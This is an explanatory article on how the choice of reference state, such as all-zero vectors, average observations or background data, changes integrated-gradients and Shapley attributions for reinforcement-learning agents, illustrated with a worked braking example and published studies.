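# What counts as a neutral reference state when attributing an agent's decisions

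## How does path attribution work, and why does it need a reference state?

Path attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each entry of the model's input a number, which is that entry's share in the output. They need a second input for comparison, the reference state, which the user has to supply. Most papers call it the baseline; users of SHAP, a popular set of attribution tools, call it background data. The best-known demonstrations use image classifiers, for which a black picture seems an obvious reference. But many agents don't receive pictures. A program that drives a simulated car may receive a table of positions and speeds, and it is far from obvious which table would be neutral.

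### Agents, observations and outputs

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its environment, acts and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the function that maps each observation to an action, or to scores or probabilities for the available actions. A structured observation has entries with separate meanings, such as speeds, distances, flags or messages.

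The driving simulator highway-env is a typical case. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observations*, the simulator's documentation page, the agent can receive a table with one row per vehicle, with its own vehicle always in the first row. The page's example has fifteen rows and seven columns, which hold a presence flag, two coordinates, two velocities, and the cosine and sine of the heading. Ten rows describe vehicles, and the other five are padded with zeros because the table has a fixed size and the simulator had no more vehicles to report.

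Path attribution explains one number at a time, so the user must first choose which number to explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out the main candidates. If the agent chooses among separate actions, the natural target is the probability of one of them. If it issues a continuous command, such as a torque, the target is the average command the policy would issue in that state. The target can also be a Q-value, the total future reward expected if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. A Q-value is a prediction about an action, but an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value also uses it as an action score. The final choice is a poor target for a gradient method because it jumps from one option to another, with no useful slope in between.

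### Why the slope at the observation is not enough

The simplest explanation of an output would be its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input entry changes a little. But the gradient can miss an important input if the output has saturated, meaning that it no longer changes with that input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, illustrates this with the function F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). F rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. If x is the closeness of the car ahead and F is the agent's score for braking, then at x = 2 the agent is braking as hard as it can, entirely because of that car. Yet the car gets no importance under the gradient, because moving it slightly would not change the score.

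Even where nothing saturates, an input's gradient can differ from its contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which is what someone deciding where to put the next euro needs to know. But if the first investment was 100,000 and the second 1,000, the first accounts for 105,000 of the predicted capital and the second for 10,000. The paper calls the gradients local attributions and these contributions global ones. A global attribution always presupposes a starting point, which in this example is an investment of zero.

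### Integrated gradients, step by step

Integrated gradients obtains a global answer by adding up gradients along a path. Let F be the output to explain, x the observation and x′ the reference state. The path is the straight line between them:

γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1.

Now follow the output along this line, writing g(α) = F(γ(α)). At the start g is F(x′), at the end it is F(x). Each entry i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

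g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ.

The fundamental theorem of calculus equates the integral of this rate from 0 to 1 with the total change, g(1) − g(0). Exchanging the sum and the integral gives

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Each term of the sum on the right is the integrated gradient of one entry. The equation is called completeness, and it means that the attributions add up to the output at the observation minus the output at the reference. It requires F to be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but decision trees do not because their output changes only in jumps. Their slope is zero everywhere else, so the gradients along the path add up to zero even when the output changes.

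In the braking example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its integral is ½. Multiplying this by the difference x − x′ = 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole braking score.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with the average gradient at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to check the attributions against F(x) − F(x′). This check is useful in the braking example, where the attribution is 0.9 with 20 points (counting the kink at x = 1 as flat) and 0.993 with 300.

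Passing the check is evidence only that the arithmetic is right. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that completeness holds for every reference, so a perfect sum cannot show that the reference was sensible. It also doesn't settle how the total is divided among the entries. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), notes that any smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same total, but each entry's share depends on the path. The argument for the straight line is symmetry: it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two entries with interchangeable roles and equal values. This argument doesn't justify the choice of reference either.

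### Changing one feature at a time

Much of the evidence about reference states comes from a related method, Baseline Shapley, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defined and named. The method starts at the reference state and switches the features to their observed values one at a time, crediting each feature with the resulting change in output. Since that change depends on which features have already switched, the method averages over all n! orders of the n features. It needs no gradients, so it also works for decision trees.

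Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley can disagree because they take different paths from the reference to the observation. If these two points are opposite corners of a box, integrated gradients follows the diagonal and Baseline Shapley follows the edges. For example, suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of (0, 0) and an observation of (1, 3). Along the diagonal, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the full change of 1. Along the edges, the features switch one at a time, and the minimum changes only at the second switch. Either feature can be second, so Baseline Shapley gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

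In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proved that the two methods agree exactly when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, or a plain product of features. They differ on other interactions. For x₁ · x₂² with a zero reference, Baseline Shapley splits the output evenly, whereas integrated gradients gives a third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. In simulations with small neural networks, Feng and colleagues found only modest differences. Both methods divide the same quantity, F(x) − F(x′), so a Shapley study that shows a bad reference distorting the total is directly relevant to integrated gradients. The study's figures for individual features are less safe to apply to integrated gradients.

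### Where the reference enters the formula

The reference appears twice in the integrated-gradients formula, first in the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. When an entry's observed value equals its reference value, this factor is zero and so is the attribution, no matter how strongly the model depends on that entry. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a hypothetical patient whose blood sugar is 0. That level would be fatal, and a model may rightly predict extreme risk because of it, but with an all-zero reference its attribution is zero.

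*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example from recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where some diseases show up as the absence of the normal pressure wave, encoded as low values. A reference of zeros matches the diseased region, so it suppresses the attribution where it should be largest. The same must happen with the padded rows of the highway table. If the agent accelerates because a row is empty, and the reference also has zeros in that row, every entry in the row receives zero attribution.

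Researchers sometimes use this factor deliberately. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies an agent that draws on a memory of past moves. Its reference is the agent's actual memory with only the actions set to zero. Everything else in the memory gets zero attribution by construction, so the explanation covers only the recorded actions.

The reference also determines which region the path crosses, and therefore which gradients enter the integral. In the braking example at x = 2, the references 0 and 4 are both a distance of 2 from the observation. The path from 0 includes the sloped part of the function and gives an attribution of 1, while the function is flat along the whole path from 4, so the attribution is 0.

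Sarpong and Commey raise a further concern about trained networks. When a path begins at zero, its early part may lie outside the training data, where training has not constrained the network's gradients. In structured observations, for example, the presence flag is 0.5 halfway between a padded row and an occupied one, a value that matches no traffic situation. Baseline Shapley avoids fractional flags but has a worse problem. In the orders that switch the flag before the coordinates, the policy receives a vehicle that exists and has zero offset, which in relative coordinates puts it on top of the agent's own car.

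### What the 2017 paper asks of a reference

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the reference by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They conclude that the output at the reference should be near zero, because F(x) − F(x′) is then nearly F(x) and the attributions can be read as dividing up the output itself. They also conclude that the reference should convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reflect properties of the observation and not of the reference.

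For an object classifier, a black image meets both requirements, which may be why they are often treated as one. But an input can meet one without the other. The 2017 paper gives the example of a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The score is as required, but the picture is still full of signal, and the attributions would contain artefacts from it.

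The opposite case is more troublesome for agents. On a road with no other cars, which is surely the driving equivalent of a black image, a driving policy may give accelerating a score close to 1 even though signal is absent. A reference that lowers that score to zero would probably have to contain a reason not to accelerate, such as a car ahead. Requiring a zero output also has no clear meaning outside classification. A steering command of zero is itself a decision to go straight, and what a Q-value of zero means depends on how the designer scaled the rewards.

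Later authors have resolved the tension differently. The robot-planning paper *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) keeps only the requirement on the output, and calls any input for which the model returns approximately zero a "null input". Geiger and colleagues call a near-neutral output "basic missingness" and consider it too weak. Their stricter "semantic missingness" also requires the reference to be a plausible state close to the observation, such as a scan of the same patient in good health. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) allows that a neutral, uninformative reference may not exist.

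### Unknown, absent or ordinary

Part of the difficulty is that "absence" covers several situations that an image classifier rarely has to tell apart. If the input describes a car ahead, the agent may lack that information, perhaps because a truck blocks the view. It may instead know that the lane is clear, or the lane may hold what it usually does, such as a car at a comfortable distance. A good driver would slow down a little in the first situation, speed up in the second and do nothing special in the third. The explanation of hard braking therefore depends on which situation is used as the reference.

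Shapley methods for agents usually use a reference in which a feature's value is unknown. Beechey and colleagues define a feature's contribution by what the agent would do without knowing its value, and they estimate this by averaging the policy's behaviour over states that the agent visits. They reject the easier method of writing a placeholder into the observation, because an agent that wasn't trained with such placeholders has no reason to treat one as a sign of missing information and will respond to it as to any other value.

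Other references represent an ordinary situation. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes the reference as the absence of signal, then uses a resting electrocardiogram on the grounds that rest is a neutral physiological state. This is a sensible choice, but a resting heart still produces plenty of signal. A recording with no signal would be a flat line. For weather and other systems that are always changing, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists several candidates, including the average for the calendar day and a reference forecast, and bases the choice on the aim of the explanation.

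The encoding of an observation can blur these meanings before anyone picks a reference. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle, an agent observes other units only if they are alive and within its sight range. *Qatten* (2020), which uses the benchmark, specifies that a unit's features all become zero if it is dead or out of sight. The agent therefore cannot tell a dead teammate from a distant one.

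The driving environment CommonRoad uses another convention. According to a reply in the CommonRoad forum thread *Default observation values for non present features*, the software fills an empty neighbour position with a fake vehicle at the limit of the sensing range, moving at the agent's own speed, to allow for cars that might be hidden from view. A relative position of zero would mean a collision.

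## How much does the explanation change when only the reference changes?

An observation can represent the absence of another car with zeros or with a fake car at the edge of the sensing range. In a two-input policy small enough to work out by hand, switching the reference from one to the other reverses the sign of one of the two attributions.

### A car that brakes for the car ahead

Suppose that a self-driving car sets its braking by the rule

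b = p(1 − d),

where p is the presence flag of a car ahead and d is the gap to it in units of 100 m. If the slot for the car ahead is empty, p is 0 and the car doesn't brake, whatever number stands in the gap entry. If the slot is occupied, braking rises from 0 at a gap of 100 m to 1 at no gap at all. The car now observes p = 1 and d = 0.2, which means a car 20 m ahead, and brakes at b = 0.8. How much of this 0.8 belongs to the presence flag, and how much to the gap?

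Some references are averages, so the example also needs data. In half of the recorded states, the slot is empty and holds (0, 0). In the other half, p is 1 and d is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The slope of b is 1 − d with respect to presence and −p with respect to the gap. On the straight line from a reference (p′, d′) to the observation (1, 0.2), both slopes change at a constant rate, so the average of each is its value at the midpoint. Integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the distance that the entry travels:

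presence: (1 − p′) · [1 − (d′ + 0.2)/2]

gap: (0.2 − d′) · [−(p′ + 1)/2]

From padded zeros, presence rises by 1 at an average slope of 0.9 and the gap rises by 0.2 at an average slope of −0.5, so their attributions are 0.9 and −0.1. From an empty slot whose gap entry is 1, presence again rises by 1, but at an average slope of only 0.4. The gap falls by 0.8 at a slope of −0.5, so each entry's attribution is 0.4.

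The mean observation is (0.5, 0.25), where the average gap includes the zeros from empty slots. With this reference, the attribution is 0.5 × 0.775 = 0.3875 for presence and −0.05 × −0.75 = 0.0375 for the gap. If the reference is instead an ordinary car at 50 m, presence does not change, so its attribution is 0, and the gap's attribution is −0.3 × −1 = 0.3.

Averaging over the data means computing the attributions from every recorded state and then averaging the results, which differs from using the average observation as the reference. Each empty state gives 0.9 to presence and −0.1 to the gap. An occupied state with gap d′ gives 0 to presence and d′ − 0.2 to the gap, and the latter averages 0.3. Weighting the empty and occupied states equally gives 0.45 for presence and 0.1 for the gap.

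| Reference (presence, gap) | Braking at the reference | Presence | Gap | Sum of both | 0.8 minus braking at the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded zeros (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Empty slot, full gap (0, 1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean observation (0.5, 0.25) | 0.375 | 0.3875 | 0.0375 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Ordinary car at 50 m (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
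| Average over the data | 0.25 (average) | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so completeness holds. The mean observation and the average over the data have different totals because the rule multiplies its inputs. Braking is 0.375 at the mean observation but averages 0.25 over the data.

### The same empty road with opposite signs

Padded zeros and the empty slot with a full gap both describe an empty road, and the car does not brake in either case. Either could therefore serve as a reference with no signal and no output. But the gap's attributed effect on braking is −0.1 with padded zeros and +0.4 with the full gap.

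Baseline Shapley gives the same figures, and its steps make the cause easier to see. Starting from padded zeros, switching presence first puts a car at zero distance and raises braking to 1. Moving that car back to 20 m lowers braking to 0.8, so presence gets 1 and the gap gets −0.2. In the other order, changing the gap of an empty slot does nothing, and switching presence then adds 0.8. Averaging the two orders gives 0.9 for presence and −0.1 for the gap.

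If the calculation starts from the full gap instead, switching presence first puts a car 100 m away and leaves braking at 0, so the gap gets all of the 0.8 when the car moves up to 20 m. Switching the gap first again gives all of the 0.8 to presence, so the average is 0.4 each. The two calculations disagree because switching presence first creates a car that is in neither the reference nor the observation, and that car touches the bumper in one calculation and is 100 m away in the other.

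The two methods agree because the braking rule can also be written as p − pd, a single feature minus a product of two, and the proof by Feng and colleagues extends to sums of this kind. Any difference between the explanations here therefore comes from the change of reference, not from a different path.

When the reference slot is empty, the attributions depend on d′, an arbitrary filler value for the gap. From a reference (0, d′), presence gets 0.9 − d′/2 and the gap gets d′/2 − 0.1. Every value of d′ describes the same empty road, and the policy ignores d′ while the slot is empty. But the gap's attribution is negative if d′ is below 0.2 and positive if it is above. If d′ is −1, which some datasets use as a code for missing values, presence gets 1.4, which is more than the total braking, and the gap gets −0.6.

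The filler also affects the average over the data. Suppose the simulator had recorded empty slots as (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), with the same traffic and policy. The last row of the table would change from 0.45 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.35, and the gap would replace presence as the leading feature.

### What a sign can tell the reader

Both signs are consistent with the policy. When a car is ahead, a larger gap always means less braking. A gap of 20 m makes the car brake less than a gap of zero would and more than a gap of 100 m would, so the sign of the attribution depends on which gap is the reference.

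Readers will probably expect a sign to mean more than this. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes a classifier that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients using, among other things, the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. The paper argues that if a larger volume moves the prediction towards "healthy", the attribution should be positive, and a negative one should point to disease. Someone who interprets the braking car's −0.1 for the gap in this way will wrongly conclude that the short gap is a reason not to brake, and they couldn't detect the mistake from the figure alone.

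Signs can also flip without any empty slots. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² with an observed x₂ of 4, where a small increase in x₂ lowers the output by about 8 times that increase. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of x₂ is the average of x₂² in the reference data, minus 16. With x₂ uniform between 2 and 5, that average is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. With x₂ uniform between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. Only the reference data changed, so someone who wants a higher output should still lower x₂, but a person who took the +12 as advice would raise it.

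### Counting the car as one thing

The two empty roads no longer conflict if presence and gap are treated as a single feature, the vehicle, because their sum is 0.8 in both. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) groups features in credit records the same way. It switches credit limit, balance and utilisation together because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one would produce a record that no applicant could have.

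If baseline Shapley switches whole vehicles, it never evaluates a row that mixes filler with observed values. Then, as long as the policy ignores the filler in empty slots, the filler cannot affect the attributions, however many vehicles there are. The filler can still affect integrated gradients, because its straight-line path passes through rows that blend filler with observed values.

Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the Shapley value of a block generally differs from the sum of the values computed separately for its fields. The two are equal in the braking example because one vehicle makes up the entire observation, so completeness fixes the total.

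Grouping still leaves open which state to compare with. Against an empty road, the car ahead accounts for 0.8 of braking. Against an ordinary car at 50 m, it accounts for 0.3, all of it due to the gap. The first comparison addresses why the agent brakes at 0.8 rather than not at all, and the second addresses why it brakes at 0.8 rather than the usual 0.5. Both answers are correct, and a user has to know which of the two questions matters. The conflict between (0, 0) and (0, 1) is worse because the question is the same, but the answer still depends on how someone chose to fill an unused entry.

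### The 2021 comparison on tabular data

A rule with two inputs shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in trained models. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison on tabular data. It used five datasets: 10,299 recordings of human movement (561 features), 50,000 card transactions (30 features), 1,993 American communities (100 features), 4,601 emails (57 features) and 7,214 criminal defendants (11 features). The researchers used integrated gradients and two related methods, DeepLift and DeepSHAP, to explain a neural network with one hidden layer, and KernelSHAP to explain a support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

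The researchers tried six kinds of reference:

- a constant vector, such as all zeros
- the expectation over a sample of training data
- the data point farthest from the observation
- a blurred copy of the observation
- the observation with Gaussian noise added
- random values drawn uniformly from each feature's valid range

Blurring makes sense for neighbouring pixels but not for columns in arbitrary order, so they averaged it over 1,000 random orders of the columns.

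To score a reference, the researchers substituted random noise for the K% of features with the highest attributions and measured the drop in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A large drop means that the classifier relied on those features.

All four methods were very sensitive to the reference, and no reference was best everywhere. The training-data expectation and the Gaussian reference generally did well. The constant and blurred references were almost identical and also competitive. The farthest point and the uniform reference often struggled to beat a random baseline, although uniform references did well in an earlier study of images. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform values fall outside the real distribution of such mixed data, and that the farthest point may be an outlier. On the card transactions, every reference did equally well.

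These results show that the choice matters for trained models, but they are a weak guide to which reference to choose. Replacing a masked feature with noise assumes something about what a missing feature looks like, and that assumption may favour some references over others. The test also ignores interactions between features, as Haug and colleagues acknowledge. They had standardised the continuous features to a mean of zero, so an all-zero constant would have been the average observation for those features. Its good performance would then be little evidence about the raw zeros in a padded slot. The results are curves of F1 against K, which do not show how often a feature's rank or sign changed.

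### How often the leading feature changes

More recent work does count changes in rank. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held fixed the input and the trained model, a transformer adapted to tables, and redrew the 100 training rows that KernelSHAP uses as its reference. They repeated this five times for each input and compared every pair of runs.

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment problems, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs. For 67.7% of the 9,000 test applicants, at least two of the five runs gave different leading features. The leading feature differed much less often on two smaller datasets, in 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes.

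The attributions themselves changed little, but many features in the credit data have attributions of similar size, so a small shift can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues caution that other random steps inside the explainer may contribute. But on Give Me Some Credit, the explainer could evaluate up to 1,024 feature combinations, enough to cover every subset of the ten features, so the redrawn reference rows are the most likely cause. Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different sets of top three features from 49% to 19%.

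In that experiment all the rows come from the same distribution, so the intended contrast never changes. Another comparison in the same paper comes closer to a real change of reference. It uses 100 cluster centres to summarise the training data, a common shortcut that makes repeated runs agree well with one another. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features obtained with cluster centres differed from those obtained with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for 100 randomly drawn rows. A user who reran the explanation to check it would see stable results and have no hint that a different reference gives another ranking.

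### When a different ranking is a different answer

Not every change of ranking is an error of this sort. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated loan applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and is using 53% of their available revolving credit. The model, a set of decision trees, declines the application, and Baseline Shapley explains the difference between this applicant's score and the scores of people who narrowly passed. The leading reason is the delinquency when the reference is a broad sample of those people, but it becomes revolving credit when the reference is passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, whose average utilisation is 27%.

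Both reasons make sense, because most people who narrowly passed had a better payment record, and those with a comparable record used less credit. The Shapley formula doesn't specify which group to use, and neither do the American rules on explaining credit refusals. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official guidance says a lender may compare the refused applicant with people who only just passed or with everyone who applied. This single simulated case shows that the leading reason can switch, but not how often it would.

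A similar shift occurs when the output is a forecast. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses a neural network to predict the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables whose states trace out two lobes. With the mean state as the reference, integrated gradients treats the two lobes roughly alike. With a state at the far edge of the left lobe as the reference, the attributions are close to zero for nearby states and grow towards the right lobe. Much of this follows from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a variable may appear important just because it is far from its reference value.

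*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also reviews a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff in which a network calculates the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a reference of zero, the attributions explain why the answer is 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they concentrate on land and mid-latitude oceans. With a map for 2025, they explain a difference of only 0.3°C and are small everywhere.

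### Zero compared with references taken from data

Zero and average references also produced different explanations in a study of models that assess risk. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in absent features, on five tabular datasets, including one of real financial transactions. All eight used the same type of approximation, to rule out differences in software. The ranking of features under an all-zero reference did not match the rankings under references sampled from the data.

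The zero reference nevertheless scored best on a deletion test, which removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Its score was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the mean reference (lower is better). A user who chose the reference by this test alone would therefore pick the one whose rankings differ from those based on real data.

The people who used the explanations did no better with any particular version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight versions made participants' decisions more accurate than no explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident.

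## Is an all-zero vector or an average observation neutral?

Users who don't choose a reference state often get zeros without noticing. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, uses zero for every input if the user supplies no reference, according to its documentation page *Integrated Gradients*. The library Alibi has the same default. Yet *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* warns that the quality of the attributions depends on the reference and that users must choose it carefully.

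The usual alternative to an all-zero vector is the average observation. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), which traces a language model's success on a task to its internal components, still names zero and the dataset average as the standard references.

### Why zero became the default

The mathematics of integrated gradients comes from economics, where the inputs are participants' demands on a shared project and the output is the project's cost. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the economic version always starts from zero demand, which seems reasonable because someone who demands nothing adds no cost.

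For neural networks, Sundararajan and colleagues needed other arguments for an all-zero baseline. An all-zero image is black, which is a valid input that people recognise as empty. A text model receives each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and they concede that a text of all-zero vectors is not a valid input. They defend it because training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words towards zero. These arguments depend on what the numbers encode, so they apply to an agent only if zero also means "nothing" in its observation.

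### What zero means in a driving observation

Two recent driving agents show how rarely it does. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy in GPUDrive, a simulator built on recorded traffic. The policy's observation has about 3,000 entries, which describe the agent's own car, its goal, up to 200 points on the road and the other vehicles within 50 m. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) presented a policy that learned from simulated driving and as little as 30 minutes of human driving. This policy receives 1,124 numbers: 11 about itself and its goal, 7 for each of 31 neighbours and 7 for each of 128 road segments.

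Both agents receive positions relative to themselves, and both simulators put zeros in the slots of missing neighbours. A relative position of zero therefore means a collision in an occupied slot but is only filler in an empty one. Neither agent's list of neighbour features includes a presence flag, so the policy can distinguish the two only by the other entries in the row, such as width and length, which are nonzero for a real vehicle. The highway-env simulator has a presence flag for this purpose, according to the Farama Foundation.

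Other entries add further meanings:

| Entry | What zero stands for |
|---|---|
| Position of a neighbour in an occupied slot | A collision |
| Any entry in a padded neighbour row | No neighbour within 50 m |
| Relative position of the goal | The agent has arrived |
| Cosine and sine of a heading, both zero | No direction, which is impossible for a real vehicle |
| Type of a road segment (2026 agent) | A lane, as opposed to a painted line or a road edge |
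| Relative speed in a cell of highway-env's grid | A vehicle as fast as the agent, or an empty cell |
| Distance measured by a laser | An object touching the car |
| A row of highway-env's time-to-collision grid | No collision expected within the time horizon |
| Any standardised entry | The average value |

For the 2026 agent, an all-zero vector describes a motionless road user with no width or length that is already at its goal. The policy could learn little about such a state in training, because the 2025 simulator removes a car once it comes within 2 m of its goal, and the 2026 training procedure discards what agents experience after arriving early. In highway-env, an all-zero table even sets the agent's own presence flag to 0.

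An all-zero vector is an even worse reference for distance sensors. An agent in the MetaDrive simulator typically scans its surroundings with 240 lasers that reach 50 m, and the software scales the readings to between 0 and 1. If a reading is the distance divided by the range, all zeros describe a car with something pressed against it on every side. A user could easily misunderstand what zero means from highway-env's documentation, which defines the lidar entry as the distance to the nearest object but gives an example with a 0 in every direction where there is no object. Anyone choosing a reference for such a sensor should check what the simulator outputs on an empty road.

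### Zero before and after scaling

The meaning of zero also depends on whether the software inserts it before or after scaling the data. The 2025 driving agent's features run from −1 to 1. If a speed between 0 and 30 m/s were mapped evenly onto that range, a zero inserted after scaling would mean 15 m/s.

Standardising a flag subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a car occupies a neighbour slot in 40% of states. The flag's average is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.49, so "empty" becomes −0.82 and "occupied" becomes 1.22. Zero now represents a flag value of 0.4, which is neither empty nor occupied.

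A CommonRoad forum user noticed that the recorded values for missing neighbours were constant for each trained agent but differed between agents. The user then found that these values all corresponded to 0.0 in the normalised data that the network received. For those agents, a zero inserted after normalisation therefore meant a missing neighbour, not a collision.

An all-zero reference can also give credit to inputs that never change. Four of the 2026 agent's entries exist so that the designers can vary its training objective, but in the published experiments they were always 0.075, −1, −1 and 1. All four change along a path that starts from zero, so they can receive attributions. But a constant input multiplied by its weight adds a fixed amount to the first layer, as the layer's bias term does. The attribution depends on how training divided the total between the two, even though only the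 total affects the policy's behaviour. An average reference avoids this problem because a constant equals its own average and gets no credit.

### No credit at the reference value

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. With an all-zero reference, a patient's fatal blood sugar of 0 therefore gets no attribution. Values close to the reference get almost none. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) shows that with a black reference, explanations of images mostly fail to highlight dark objects.

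A feature gets no credit when its value equals the reference value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that this is part of what a reference is for, since a missing feature should get no credit. But it becomes a problem when the value that stands for "missing" is also a meaningful value. For example, a driving agent may hold its speed because the car ahead is going exactly as fast. Their relative speed is then 0, so it gets no credit with a zero reference, even though it is the reason for the decision.

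Numbered categories produce a similar artefact. The 2026 agent's road segments have type 0 for a lane, 1 for a line and 2 for an edge. With a zero reference, the type of a lane can never receive credit, while the slope for an edge is multiplied by 2. If the designers had numbered the types in reverse, the type of an edge could never receive credit.

An average reference shifts the blind spot from zero to average values. A patient's average blood sugar would get no attribution, even if it keeps the predicted risk low. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* treats this as correct, because a variable near its average does little to move the prediction away from the average prediction. That reasoning suits the question of why this patient differs from others, but not the question of what is keeping the patient healthy.

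### Zeros against background events in particle physics

Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) argue against an all-zero reference for particle physics data in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*. They trained a small network to distinguish simulated collisions that produce two hypothetical heavy quarks from background collisions, which known physics explains. Some of their features cannot be zero, and an all-zero event generally corresponds to no physical object. Zero can also carry information, as with an angle between −π and π, where it is a particular direction.

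The researchers generated about a million events and used half of them for training. They then explained 5,000 heavy-quark events with three references:

- a vector of zeros
- about 200 background events, roughly 20 from each of ten physical processes, all with equal weight
- the same background events, weighted by how often each process occurs

They compared the rankings by retraining the network on only the top k features and measuring its accuracy. The rankings from both background references gave higher accuracy than the ranking from zeros until k reached about 15, and accuracy levelled off at around 12 features. All three rankings put the summed sideways momentum of the particles first. But the top five features under the zero reference didn't include two that the researchers expected to matter, the momentum of the lepton (a light particle such as an electron) and the missing energy.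 Weighting the background by frequency improved accuracy only slightly.

This is decent evidence against using zeros, but not much evidence for or against using average observations. Bardhan and colleagues call their reference an averaged baseline, but they averaged the attributions from real events and never used an average event. Retraining also measures which features are useful to a new network, and the original network may have relied on different ones. When Bardhan and colleagues tested the original network by removing features, they found no clear pattern, probably because many features overlap.

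### Average observations that cannot occur

For some data, an average is the obvious choice. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) uses a black image as the reference for handwritten digits but an average patient for prostate cancer records, because a patient whose features contain no information makes little sense. An attribution then describes how the patient being explained differs from the population.

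An average traffic scene may not be imaginable in the way an average patient is, because averaging treats each entry separately, regardless of the rules that connect them. If a slot is occupied half the time, its average presence flag is 0.5, which represents half a car. If one recorded neighbour is in the lane to the left and another is in the lane to the right, their average position is directly in front of the agent.

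This problem is worse for the 2026 agent because its simulator orders neighbours by index number rather than position. The same slot may hold a car ahead in one state and a car behind in the next. When traffic surrounds the agent fairly evenly, the average position in every slot is close to (0, 0), so the average observation shares the zero vector's defect of placing neighbours on top of the agent.

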